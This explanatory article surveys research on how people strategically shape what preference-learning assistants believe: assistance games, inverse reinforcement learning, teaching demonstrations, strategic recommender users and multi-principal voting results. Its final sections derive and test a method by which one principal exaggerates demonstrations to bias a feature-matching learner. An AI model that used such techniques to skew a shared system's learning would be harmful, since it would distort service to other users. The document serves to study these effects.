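# How principals strategically shape what a learning assistant believes about their preferences over repeated interaction

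## How an assistant learns preferences from behaviour, and what it means to shape its beliefs

Many AI systems infer what people want from what they do. A music service counts the songs a listener skips, and a writing tool tracks the suggestions a user deletes. Such a system is an assistant, and the person or people it acts for are its principals. Any behaviour that the assistant observes and treats as evidence of preferences is a demonstration, even if nobody intended it as one. People often know that a system is learning from them, which gives them a reason to act in ways that influence what it concludes. A listener may play a new favourite genre more than she otherwise would, so that the service learns her taste sooner. She may also skip a song she enjoys, because playing it once could fill her recommendations with similar songs. Researchers in game theory and computer science study when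 such behaviour benefits the principal, when it helps the assistant and when it misleads the assistant.

The learning can be mundane. *Promptile* (2026) describes a tool that stores fragments of a user's past prompts to language models and suggests them again. It records whether she accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each fragment. If she repeatedly rewrites a preference, the tool saves her version and ranks it higher in similar contexts. It ranks fragments she often removes lower. Users adapt as well. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) models a person's prompts as a response to all earlier exchanges, and cites studies in which people changed their prompts to get better results.

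### The assistance game

The usual model is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human, the principal, and a robot, the assistant. The world they share has a set of states, and each player has a set of actions. A reward function R gives the payoff for every combination of state and actions, given a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. At the start, θ is drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. In every round both players act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The assistant's only aim is therefore the principal's payoff, but it does not know what she values.

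Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the older name for an assistance game, and many papers use the two names interchangeably. In an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell instead called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning the simplest base case of an assistance game.

The assistant holds what it knows about θ as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two players lose nothing if their policies depend only on the current state of the world and this belief. Under such policies, the principal's past actions can influence the assistant's later ones only through the belief or through changes she has made to the world. One version of the game splits play into a learning phase, in which the assistant observes, and a use phase, in which it acts alone on what it inferred. In the use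 phase, it does best to act as though θ equalled the average of its belief. For example, if its belief is spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, it acts as though θ were 1/6.

When the game repeats, each action both earns reward now and signals a preference. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this case. The person and the assistant learn separately, and the person's preferences may change from round to round. Over time, their joint reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false, so working out what actions mean is hard even when both players want exactly the same thing.

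### From choices to preferences

An assistant can infer preferences from actions using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a reward function and produces behaviour that earns a lot of reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set usually has many members. For example, somebody who walks to the same café every morning may love the coffee, the walk or the company. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) keeps all the candidates, assigning each a prior probability and using Bayes' rule to update these probabilities after each observed action.

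Bayes' rule needs to know how likely a person with given preferences is to take a given action. Most researchers answer with the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, which *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces to work by Luce in 1959. In this model the probability of an action a is proportional to exp(βR(a)), so that

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(a′)),

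where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person. (When actions have later consequences, R(a) gives way to the total reward that follows from a.) People mostly choose what they like better, and they do so more reliably when the difference is large. The number β says how reliably. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they always choose the best option.

The model is old but still in use. Developers of language models commonly ask raters which of two responses is better, fit a reward function to the answers and train the model to score well on it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes noisy choice as the standard account of the rater in this procedure, usually with one fixed β for everybody. Developers can also fit a reward to demonstrations alone. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and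 Nagpal (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell 4,000 demonstration answers from a small language model's own answers, using eight features such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length, and used the classifier's score as the reward. After the small model was trained to imitate the demonstrations, an AI judge preferred its answers to the original model's in 79.0% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Further training on the inferred reward raised that to 85.8%. Another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the demonstrations, so the experiment tests the inference method but provides little evidence about people.

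In simulations for *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), an assistant that assumed too high a β put nearly all its confidence in a few reward functions and did badly when the person made mistakes. Assuming too low a β was the safer error.

### Tea or coffee

Suppose a person prefers either tea or coffee, by one unit of payoff per cup. The assistant does not know which, starts at even odds, and uses the noisy-choice model with β = 1. Under this model, someone who prefers tea picks it with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%, and someone who prefers coffee picks tea with probability 1/(e + 1), about 27%. A person who prefers tea is therefore e times (about 2.7 times) as likely to pick it as a person who prefers coffee.

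By Bayes' rule, each cup of tea multiplies the odds of "prefers tea" by e. The assistant's belief in that hypothesis is 73% after one cup, 88% after two and 95% after three.

Now suppose the person prefers coffee. She can still produce the same 95% belief that she prefers tea by drinking three cups of tea, giving up the one unit she would have gained from coffee each time. Planting the false belief is therefore worthwhile if it later brings her more than about three units. If it brings her a tenth of a unit a day, she breaks even after a month. She gives up less if the assistant expects people to choose very consistently, because each cup then moves its belief further. At β = 2, one cup of tea moves the belief to 88% and two cups move it to 98%.

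A coffee drinker has no reason to pass for a tea drinker if the assistant serves only her and its only job is to bring her a drink. She would give up three units for a supply of tea she does not want. Giving the assistant a false belief becomes useful when it would not simply act on her true preferences. It may serve other people too, or its model of her may be too crude for it to bring her what she likes when she behaves naturally.

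### What counts as shaping

Shaping means choosing behaviour partly for its effect on what the assistant will believe and later do. A person who behaves naively instead does what is best for themselves now, without regard to what the assistant learns from it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) makes this distinction for users of online platforms. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) makes it for people working beside robots and calls the naive person "solipsistic".

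A naive principal picks the behaviour b that maximises her immediate payoff u(b). A principal who shapes maximises u(b) + V(b), where V(b) is the payoff she expects from what the assistant does after seeing b. When there is no later round, V(b) is zero and the two principals behave the same way, as in the model in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024). Shaping does not require deceit. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes a user with an unusual interest who likes, comments on and watches videos about it more often than she wants to in the moment, because she wants more of them in her feed. Her shaping gives the platform a better idea of what she wants to see.

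Several other things distort an assistant's beliefs and are easy to confuse with shaping, such as plain error. A coffee drinker who chooses with β = 1 will accidentally drink tea three times running about 2% of the time, and the assistant can't tell from the cups whether she meant to. Shaping depends on how the assistant learns. Cen and colleagues point out that a strategic user adapts to the platform's algorithm, while a naive user behaves the same way whatever the algorithm. By this test, systematic mistakes and bad habits are not shaping either. A person who watches junk videos against her better judgement, for example, is not trying to tell the platform anything. Such behaviour can still ruin the inference, because, as *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues, a model of choice that fails to explain what people do when their preferences are known will not recover unknown preferences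 either.

Shaping an assistant's beliefs differs from maliciously corrupting its data, though both change what the system learns. An attacker fabricates records to damage or exploit the system, whereas a principal who shapes wants the assistant to serve her and makes real choices that she has to live with. The boundary is blurred in places. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) mentions fans who might use spam-like activity to promote a favourite musician, which is ordinary listening pushed to the point of abuse.

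A person can also mislead the assistant by answering a direct question falsely. Saying "I prefer tea" does not in itself change a coffee drinker's payoff, and game theorists call such messages cheap talk. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses an assistance game with messages of this kind. Demonstrations directly affect the person's payoff, so the assistant has some reason to trust them more.

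Finally, the assistant can also influence the person. If an eager assistant served her tea for weeks and she came to like it, θ itself would have changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies that separate problem. In shaping, her true preferences stay the same and only the evidence about them changes.

### Best responses, dominant strategies and leaders

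In game theory, a player's best response is the policy that earns that player the most, given what the other players do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that inverse reinforcement learning is the assistant's best response to a naive principal. They also showed that naive behaviour need not be the principal's best response to an assistant that learns this way, since even a fully cooperative principal may do better by teaching.

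A dominant strategy is at least as good for a player as any other strategy, whatever the other players do. If the assistant ignored what the coffee drinker drank, choosing coffee would be a dominant strategy for her. Once the assistant learns from her choices, her best choice may depend on how it learns and who else it is learning from.

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the follower, takes the other player's behaviour as given and responds to it. Leading is valuable because the leader can choose with that response in mind. In the tea example the principal leads, because she drinks and the assistant responds to what it saw. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that whoever updates more slowly ends up leading. They cite ride-share drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage,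 and come back when fares have risen. The company moved first in the sense that it wrote the algorithm, but the algorithm reacts so quickly that the drivers can plan around its reaction.

### When shaping arises

A principal can gain from shaping an assistant's beliefs when she knows that it is learning from her, the assistant will act on what it learns in ways she cares about, and behaving naively would not lead it to take the actions she prefers.

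Classic inverse reinforcement learning treats behaviour as though the person did not know that a robot was watching, as Hadfield-Menell told the AXRP podcast, and people who do know will often act differently. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that their expert follows a fixed policy, which does not change with anything observed along the way. A principal can try to shape the assistant's beliefs without understanding the assistant correctly. In the model of Cen and colleagues, her choices depend on what she believes about the algorithm, so a mistaken theory is enough to make her try, though perhaps not enough for her to succeed.

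The second condition is how much weight the person gives to future payoffs. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) defines a person's total payoff as α times her payoff in the learning phase plus (1 − α) times her payoff in the use phase. When α = 1, only the demonstration counts, so she behaves naively. As α falls, the same sacrifice in the learning phase becomes more worthwhile because the use phase counts for more. The effort required also discourages shaping, and *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* expects most users to behave non-strategically.

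The third condition often fails, and then honest and strategic behaviour are the same. Cen and colleagues work out exactly when the two coincide on a simple film platform. The platform sorts its films into horror and comedy, and classifies each user as someone who clicks only on horror, only on comedy or on anything. Suppose it has 100 films of each kind, and a viewer enjoys 60 of the horror films and 10 of the comedies. If she clicks on whatever she enjoys, the platform concludes that she will watch anything and shows her equal amounts of both, so she likes 35% of what it recommends. If she ignores the ten comedies, it classifies her as a pure horror fan and she likes about 60%. The platform also gains, because it earns money from clicks.

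If all her favourites had been horror films, clicking naturally would have given her the better feed. In this model, naive behaviour is best exactly when everything the viewer enjoys falls into just one of the platform's two categories, provided that she likes a different share of each category and the platform rarely recommends at random. So a mismatch between a person and the assistant's model of people can be enough to make shaping worthwhile, even when nobody else is involved. With several principals, shaping can be worthwhile without this mismatch, because an assistant that infers each one's preferences perfectly may still have to disappoint some of them.

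## Teaching and misleading

Even a principal who shares all her assistant's goals can benefit from teaching it, because the actions with the highest immediate reward may reveal little about what she wants.

### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with an example about office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the principal and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The assistant initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The principal moves first and makes two items, in any combination. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

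Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. If she behaves naively, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, against 1.00 for one of each. An assistant that expects naive behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of its belief, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to her, but 50 of each would have been worth 50. If she had made one of each, she would have lost 0.02 on her own items and gained 4.1 on the assistant's.

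If she makes one of each and the assistant then makes 50 of each, the result is worth 51 to her. If she makes two staples and the assistant then makes 90 more, the result is worth 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should teach the assistant by making one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.554, whereas a naive person would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. An assistant that already knew θ would make 50 of each when θ is between 0.444 and 0.556, so teaching avoids almost all of the loss that the assistant's ignorance would have caused.

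Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to move around a grid. The rewards form smooth hills and hollows. The person and the robot both know where these are centred, but only the person knows how good or bad each one is. For the first half of the game, she starts in the middle of the grid and moves around it while the robot observes and infers a reward function. The robot then starts from a random square and acts alone.

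One of their maps has two areas of high reward. An expert heads straight for the better one and stays there. The robot learns little from this except where the highest reward is, so if it later starts beside the other good area, it has little reason to stop there. A teacher visits both areas, so the robot infers a map much closer to the true one.

To find the teacher's path, the researchers summarise each path τ by a list of numbers φ(τ), which records how much of each hill or hollow it takes in. The reward from the path is then φ(τ)·θ, where θ lists the person's values. They work out φ_θ, the numbers the robot would expect on average from somebody with those values, and choose the path that maximises

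φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be understood. The robot expects a slightly erratic expert, whose many possible paths would together cover both good areas, and the teacher reproduces that average coverage in a single path.

Across 500 randomly drawn sets of values, the robot did better after teaching than after expert behaviour on every measure, including how much reward it lost by acting on its inferences. It learned best when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the person's choices. It learned nothing from her path if it expected her choices to be pure noise. If it expected them to be perfect, many different preferences predicted the same path, so she couldn't show it which were hers.

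Teaching also emerges when both sides plan together. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a faster way to solve assistance games and applied it to larger ones. In the solutions, the human teaches, the robot interprets her actions as teaching, and she ends up with a higher payoff. However, these humans were all computed policies, which account for the robot's reasoning far better than most people do.

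### Showing and doing

People do teach in roughly this way. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues observe that a good example rules out the alternatives. The numbers 2, 2 and 2 are all even, but 2, 18 and 202 teach the idea of an even number much better. In their model, a person showing a task is more likely to choose a path the more strongly it would convince an observer of the true reward function. The observer believes that the person is simply doing the task.

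Their first experiment put 60 people on a grid with three possible goals. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The "showing" group's bonus depended on how well a partner who would see their moves did at the task. For two of the goals, the model predicts that people who are showing will prefer the route that is harder to confuse with a route to another goal. The showing group took that route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group, even though reaching the goal would have revealed which one it was. The showing group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

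In the second experiment, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or make participants lose two points, and the 60 participants knew which colours were safe. One group only collected points. The other group also earned whatever a learner would later score on a different grid after seeing their path. People in this second group walked over a wider variety of safe colours and often doubled back, returning to a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the first group. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not account for teaching, recovered the true rewards better from their paths than from the first group's.

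The two groups won about the same number of points, because players did not lose any points by taking a detour over safe tiles. The experiment therefore shows that people will teach when they lose nothing by it and share in the learner's success, but it gives little evidence of how much they would sacrifice to teach.

### When the assistant assumes the wrong kind of person

A pause or a detour communicates something only if the observer realises that it is meant to. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that communicative demonstration depends on this shared understanding. An assistant often has no way of knowing whether it and the principal share that understanding.

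Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the problem with a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and needs to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a naive ("literal") person uses grass and pavement equally often, while a teaching ("pedagogic") person always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is naive, its belief that grass is allowed falls to one third. If it assumes the person is teaching, its belief falls to zero, since a teacher would have used the grass. When grass is allowed and the person is naive, a robot that assumes teaching will therefore wrongly conclude that grass is forbidden half the time. The opposite mistake is milder, because a robot that takes a teacher for a naive person draws the right conclusion too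 weakly.

Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds in every game where person and assistant receive the same payoff U. Let H₀ be the naive person and R₀ the assistant's best response to her. Let H₁ be a teaching person, who does at least as well with R₀ as the naive person does, and R₁ the assistant's best response to the teacher. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best reply to H₁, the second because H₁ improves on H₀ when paired with R₀, and the last because R₀ is the best reply to H₀. So an assistant that wrongly assumes teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes naivety. This holds even if the teacher is imperfect.

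Milli and Dragan ran an assistant that assumed teaching and one that assumed naive behaviour on the coloured-tile data from Ho and colleagues. Even with people who were trying to teach, the assistant that assumed naive behaviour guessed the rewards slightly more accurately, though the difference was not statistically significant. In theory, the assistant that correctly assumed teaching should have done best. Part of the explanation is that the teaching model fitted only 70.0% of the people in the showing group better than the naive model did. In simulations with that mixture of people, the accuracy of the assistant that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the other assistant was hardly affected. The fall was too small to account for the result, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways that nobody had modelled.

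A more realistic model of people may not solve this, because predicting behaviour and inferring preferences are different tasks. Milli and Dragan give an example with nine observations in which a model that matches the frequency of every choice exactly identifies the true preferences less well than a distorted model. One preference is twice as common as the other, but the assistant starts by treating them as equally likely. The distortion happens to offset this error, so removing only the distortion makes the assistant's inferences less accurate.

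The most informative teaching is also the most fragile. Hadfield-Menell described an extreme case in the AXRP interview with Filan (2021). If a person faced no penalty for her moves in a training maze, she could ignore the maze and use left and right as binary digits to spell out her preferences in as much detail as she liked. But if the assistant decoded the message with a slightly different scheme, there would be no limit to how badly it might behave, and it could even pursue the opposite of what she wanted. Ordinary behaviour conveys less, but learning from it only requires that people mostly act on their preferences.

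### Strategic users and a platform that changes

Cen and colleagues study shaping when the assistant is a platform whose interests only partly match the user's. Before play begins, the platform commits to an algorithm and a finite set of user models, each describing how a user might respond to what they see. The user knows both and chooses a strategy. In each round, the platform offers an item Z and the user responds with a behaviour B. The platform then receives a payoff V(Z, B), and the user receives U(Z, B). The platform updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and its algorithm uses that belief to choose the next offer.

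Over time, the platform's belief settles on the user models that best fit the user's behaviour. A strategic user works out where that belief would settle under each strategy, then picks the strategy with the highest long-run payoff, after subtracting a penalty for the effort of departing from naive behaviour. Because only her long-run payoff matters, the platform cannot remove her incentive to act strategically by waiting before it uses new data.

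While the algorithm stays fixed, a user's strategic shaping can help the platform. If their payoffs are identical, she behaves strategically only when doing so raises the payoff they share, since she could always behave naively instead. Shaping can also help when their payoffs differ. On the film platform described earlier, the company earns from every click, while the viewer gains from clicking on a film she likes and loses from clicking on one she dislikes. A naive viewer clicks only on films she likes, so her payoff equals the platform's. If she can earn more by being strategic, total clicks must rise by at least as much, because any click on a disliked film lowers her payoff.

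Problems arise when the platform changes its algorithm. Suppose it has 100 horror films, of which a viewer likes 75, and 100 comedies, of which she likes 50. As in the earlier example, she does better by clicking as if she liked only horror, because she then likes about 75% of what she sees, compared with 62.5% if she clicked naturally. She ignores 50 comedies that she would have enjoyed. The platform correctly expects her to click on about three quarters of its recommendations.

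The platform now considers showing films flagged as toxic much less often. The flags happen to fall on the 75 horror films she likes and the 50 comedies she dislikes. In the platform's data, she clicks on horror and never on comedy, so it predicts that clicks would fall slightly. But if it made the change, almost all the horror films it recommended would be ones she dislikes. She would switch to clicking only on comedies, the platform would reclassify her as a comedy fan, and she would like nearly everything it showed her. Her click rate would rise from about 75% to almost 100%.

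The prediction fails because the platform attributes each ignored comedy to her taste alone, when she ignored comedies because clicking on them under the old algorithm would have filled half her feed with them. Her behaviour depended on both her preferences and the algorithm, and the data don't separate the two. The platform's forecast changes the algorithm but assumes her behaviour will stay the same. The platform can't detect this error from its existing records, because its predictions under the old algorithm were right.

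More detailed user models would not necessarily help. Cen and colleagues prove that the forecast can be badly wrong even when the platform can model almost any behaviour and the new algorithm is very close to the old one. Two strategies may be almost equally good for the user, so a tiny change in the algorithm can make her switch. The proof uses payoffs chosen to produce this effect, so it does not show that the effect is common. The problem does not arise with naive users, whose response to an item depends only on the item. Data gathered under one algorithm then carry over to another, and the platform can make its forecasts as accurate as it likes by using sufficiently detailed user models.

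Adding user models can reduce the platform's payoff. A strategic user may rely on the platform misreading her in a way that suits her. If a new model fits her current behaviour better but leads to a worse feed, she has to distort her behaviour further to get the recommendations she wants, and the platform may lose clicks.

### Three tests for misleading

The film viewer gave the platform a false belief about comedies, yet both of them gained until the algorithm changed. Whether she misled it depends on which effect matters. Three tests separate the possibilities, each comparing the outcome with what would have happened had she behaved naively:

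- **Accuracy:** is the assistant's final belief further from the truth?
- **Benefit:** is the principal better served, after counting what the shaping cost her?
- **Effect on others:** are other people worse served?

The accuracy test needs care even in the office-supplies example, because the same demonstration can be more or less misleading depending on how the assistant interprets it. If the assistant expects naive behaviour and sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. Its estimate is now off by only 0.01 instead of 0.24, but it has ruled out the true value, 0.49. An assistant that expected teaching would conclude that θ lies between 0.446 and 0.554, which keeps the estimate close without ruling out the true value.

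**Skipping a liked song.** A listener enjoys a ballad but skips it because playing it would fill her recommendations with ballads. Hadfield-Menell said in the AXRP interview that he knows people who avoid clicks for this reason, and participants in a laboratory experiment with a music player also adjusted their choices to influence later recommendations. Suppose she wants 5% of the songs she hears to be ballads, but the service would raise that to 40% if she played the song and to zero if she skipped it. Skipping gives the service a false belief about the song but a better estimate of how many ballads she wants. It serves her better than playing the song if too many ballads would annoy her more than having none. Other listeners may be worse served if the service pools its data and concludes that people like her dislike the song. As with the ignored comedies, if the service later stops overreacting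 to single plays, her old skips will still keep it from recommending music she would now welcome.

**Exaggerating to correct a known bias.** A user likes her room at 22°C, but her thermostat estimates her preference as halfway between her setting and a default of 20°C. If she sets it to 22°C, it infers 21°C, so she has to set it to 24°C for it to infer 22°C. The higher setting misstates her preference but leads the thermostat to estimate it correctly. She is better off exaggerating if the correct estimate is worth a few hours of excess heat. Hadfield-Menell has similarly said that he can give robots better information because he has built and trained them and knows what mistakes they are likely to make. Users who exaggerate what distinguishes them from others may be doing the same.

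Exaggerating works only if she is right about the bias. If the thermostat moves three quarters of the way towards her setting, it will infer 23°C from an exaggerated setting and 21.5°C from an honest one, which is closer to what she wants. If the manufacturer removes the bias and reprocesses the old data, the thermostat will infer 24°C. Even an accurate belief can hurt someone else, because a housemate who prefers 20°C was better off when the thermostat underestimated the temperature she wanted.

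A user may act like the person she wants to become. For example, a viewer who prefers sitcoms might watch documentaries, hoping that a feed full of them will help change her habits. Cen and colleagues describe a related case, in which a user is sometimes in the mood for "junk" videos and sometimes for "healthy" ones, but the platform can model only one of these moods. She may then be better off using the platform in only one mood, or keeping two accounts.

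Here the accuracy test depends on what θ stands for. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that it could represent how somebody feels from day to day, or something more stable that she would want the system to serve overall. Choosing documentaries misrepresents her present tastes but may accurately reflect what she wants for herself. The benefit test depends on when someone applies it. If her tastes change, the assistant's belief becomes accurate and she may be glad of the feed. If she gives up after two weeks, she will have spent several evenings on films she did not enjoy, and her feed will be full of similar ones. If the platform pools its data, her choices may also worsen other viewers' recommendations, because it will overestimate how much people like her enjoy documentaries.

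## Several principals and the incentive to exaggerate

Suppose an assistant makes a single pot of tea or coffee for a household where everyone but one person prefers tea. The coffee drinker may benefit from acting as though she cares about coffee more than she does. Fickinger and colleagues model such cases as a multi-principal assistance game, in which one assistant acts for N people who may want very different things and starts out uncertain about what each of them wants.

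Each principal i has a private reward function Rᵢ. In the learning phase she demonstrates a trajectory τᵢ, a sequence of states and actions. The assistant observes all N trajectories and then produces one of its own, aiming to maximise social welfare, defined here as the sum of the principals' payoffs. A designer could instead have the assistant maximise the payoff of the worst-off principal.

With one principal, the principal and the assistant received the same reward. With several, the assistant tries to maximise their total reward while each principal cares about her own part of it, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. The assistant's behaviour after seeing principal i's demonstration τᵢ and the other principals' demonstrations τ₋ᵢ is g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ). If principal i cares only about the use phase, she picks the τᵢ that maximises her expected payoff Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ)), whether or not that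 trajectory resembles anything she enjoys.

Even honest demonstrations can fail to show the assistant which action is best overall. In a second paper from 2020, Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three actions. The actions are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to the other. The second action has the highest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for either of the others, but each person honestly demonstrates her own favourite, so neither demonstrates the second. To find this compromise, the assistant has to learn how strongly people feel about their second choices, but any behaviour that conveys this also lets them exaggerate.

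### Demonstrations as votes

A straightforward mechanism is a decision rule that gives every principal a dominant strategy, so nobody has to guess what anyone else will demonstrate.

Ordinary rules easily fail this test. Suppose an assistant cooks for three housemates and makes whichever dish most of them cooked last week, choosing at random if there is a tie. Ana doesn't mind what she cooks herself, but she values the assistant's pasta at 1, its curry at 0.9 and its soup at 0. Her best demonstration depends on what the other two cook. If one cooks curry and the other cooks soup, cooking pasta would produce a three-way tie worth about 0.63 to her, while cooking curry would guarantee her curry, worth 0.9. If they cook pasta and soup, she should cook pasta.

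No counting rule solves this problem in general. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, studied game forms, which specify what each player can do and what outcome follows, but not how much anyone values the outcomes. Suppose that chance plays no role, at least three outcomes are possible and players may have any preferences. Then a game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy only if one player is a dictator, who can secure any possible outcome regardless of what the others do.

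Letting the assistant use chance helps only a little. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, settled the case in which people submit rankings, and Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result to any game form with finitely many players, strategies and outcomes. Every straightforward rule is a lottery over rules of two simple types:

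- A duple rule restricts the outcome to a fixed pair. The assistant might cook only pasta or curry and follow the majority. Nobody gains by voting against her preference, but the household never gets soup, even if all three love it.
- A unilateral rule lets only one person influence the outcome. The assistant might look only at what Ana cooked.

One such lottery is random dictatorship, in which the assistant draws a name and does what that person wants. No one gains by exaggerating, because a person's demonstration matters only when her name is drawn. Gibbard proved that, among rules based on rankings that give no one a reason to lie, only lotteries over dictators never pick an outcome when another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. But in the example with two people and three actions, a coin toss between the two dictators gives each person 0.3 on average, less than the 0.4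 each would get from the compromise.

### Do the premises hold for assistants?

Fickinger and colleagues apply the 1978 theorem to learning from demonstrations. Their argument relies on five premises:

- Demonstrations work like ballots. The number of possible trajectories is finite, and the assistant's rule turns each combination of demonstrations into a trajectory or a lottery over trajectories.
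- The principals care only about what the assistant does afterwards.
- No money changes hands.
- The principals may have any preferences over the outcomes.
- A good rule gives everybody a dominant strategy.

If all five hold, the assistant can use only lotteries over duple and unilateral rules. (The formal statement concerns "versatile" demonstrations, which are dominant for a whole range of similar preferences and not just for one exact set of payoffs.)

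The comparison with ballots is sound, because in a world with one state and one round, demonstrating an action is the same as voting for it. The second premise fails when the demonstration itself brings the principal gains or losses, and Fickinger and colleagues base their proposed collegial mechanisms on this. For deterministic rules, they argued in an earlier paper that the impossibility persists as long as the learning phase has little enough weight. Payments can also restore honesty in some settings, but many assistants have no way to charge the people they serve.

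The premise about preferences is weaker than it looks. Fickinger and colleagues defend it by pointing out that rewards in real tasks can take many forms, often with several separate peaks. But in their own model rewards add up step by step, which rules out some preferences over trajectories. Suppose an assistant chooses between tea and coffee and then between jazz and silence, and each person's payoff is the value of the drink plus the value of the music. A majority vote on each choice can produce four different evenings and has no dictator. Voting honestly is still a dominant strategy, because a vote about the drink can't affect the music. Gibbard's theorem excludes this rule only because it allows for people who want jazz with coffee and silence with tea. The theorem applies in full to a single choice among three or more options, but an assistant that makes many separate decisions may have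 more room to avoid both dictatorship and dishonesty than the theorem suggests.

A designer can also drop the requirement of dominant strategies and accept a rule that produces tolerable results even though people behave strategically.

### How to bias an assistant that matches averages

Even a manipulable rule would be safe in practice if nobody could work out how to manipulate it. Fickinger and colleagues show that this hope fails for a widely used family of methods. As in the teaching simulation on a grid, φ(τ) lists a trajectory's features, and its reward is ω·φ(τ) for some list of weights ω. The assistant applies the noisy-choice model with β = 1 and the same weights for everybody. It then looks for the weights that make the N demonstrations most likely, by maximising

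ω·Σφ(τᵢ) − N log Z(ω),

where Z(ω) is the sum of exp(ω·φ(τ)) over all possible trajectories. At the maximum the gradient is zero. The gradient of log Z(ω) is the average of φ(τ) that the weights predict, written E_ω[φ(τ)], so

E_ω[φ(τ)] = (1/N) Σφ(τᵢ).

The behaviour the assistant predicts therefore has the same features, on average, as the demonstrations it saw. Methods that work this way are called feature-matching methods.

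Now suppose a principal wants the assistant to behave exactly as would suit her, with features φ*. She needs the average of all N demonstrations to equal φ*. Solving for her own gives

φ(τᵢ) = Nφ* − Σφ(τⱼ),

where the sum now covers everyone except her. She demonstrates N times her target, minus what the others have already shown.

In a simple example, three neighbours teach a robot how to spend an hour in their shared garden. The only feature is minutes spent on the vegetables, and the robot averages their demonstrations. Two of them demonstrate 20 and 30 minutes. The third wants the robot to spend 30 minutes, so she demonstrates 90 − 50 = 40. If she wanted it to spend the whole hour on vegetables, she would need to demonstrate 130 minutes, but she can demonstrate at most 60, which brings the average to about 37. She only needs to know the total of the other demonstrations, not each one.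 She has to exaggerate more in a larger group, because in a group of N, changing one demonstration moves the average by only 1/N as much.

When the exact target is out of reach, she looks for the feasible demonstration whose features come closest to it. Fickinger and colleagues write this as a least-squares problem. The unknowns are how often she takes each action in each state at each time, and the constraints allow her to be only where her previous actions could have taken her. A computer can solve this problem in time polynomial in the size of the world, and doing so took very little time in their tests. The method uses closeness in features as a stand-in for payoff, so the earlier of the two papers calls the result an approximate best response. It also assumes that she knows the features and the others' total, which an ordinary user would have to guess.

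The same paper tested the attack on a five-by-six grid with three features and 40-step trajectories. Two simulated people each gave the robot one demonstration. The strategic person valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. Her best demonstration was the honest one when her partner valued only the first feature, which she liked almost as much as her favourite. When her partner valued only the third feature, which was worthless to her, the solver found a better demonstration than the honest one. Her best demonstration therefore depended on her partner's preferences, so the method is not straightforward.

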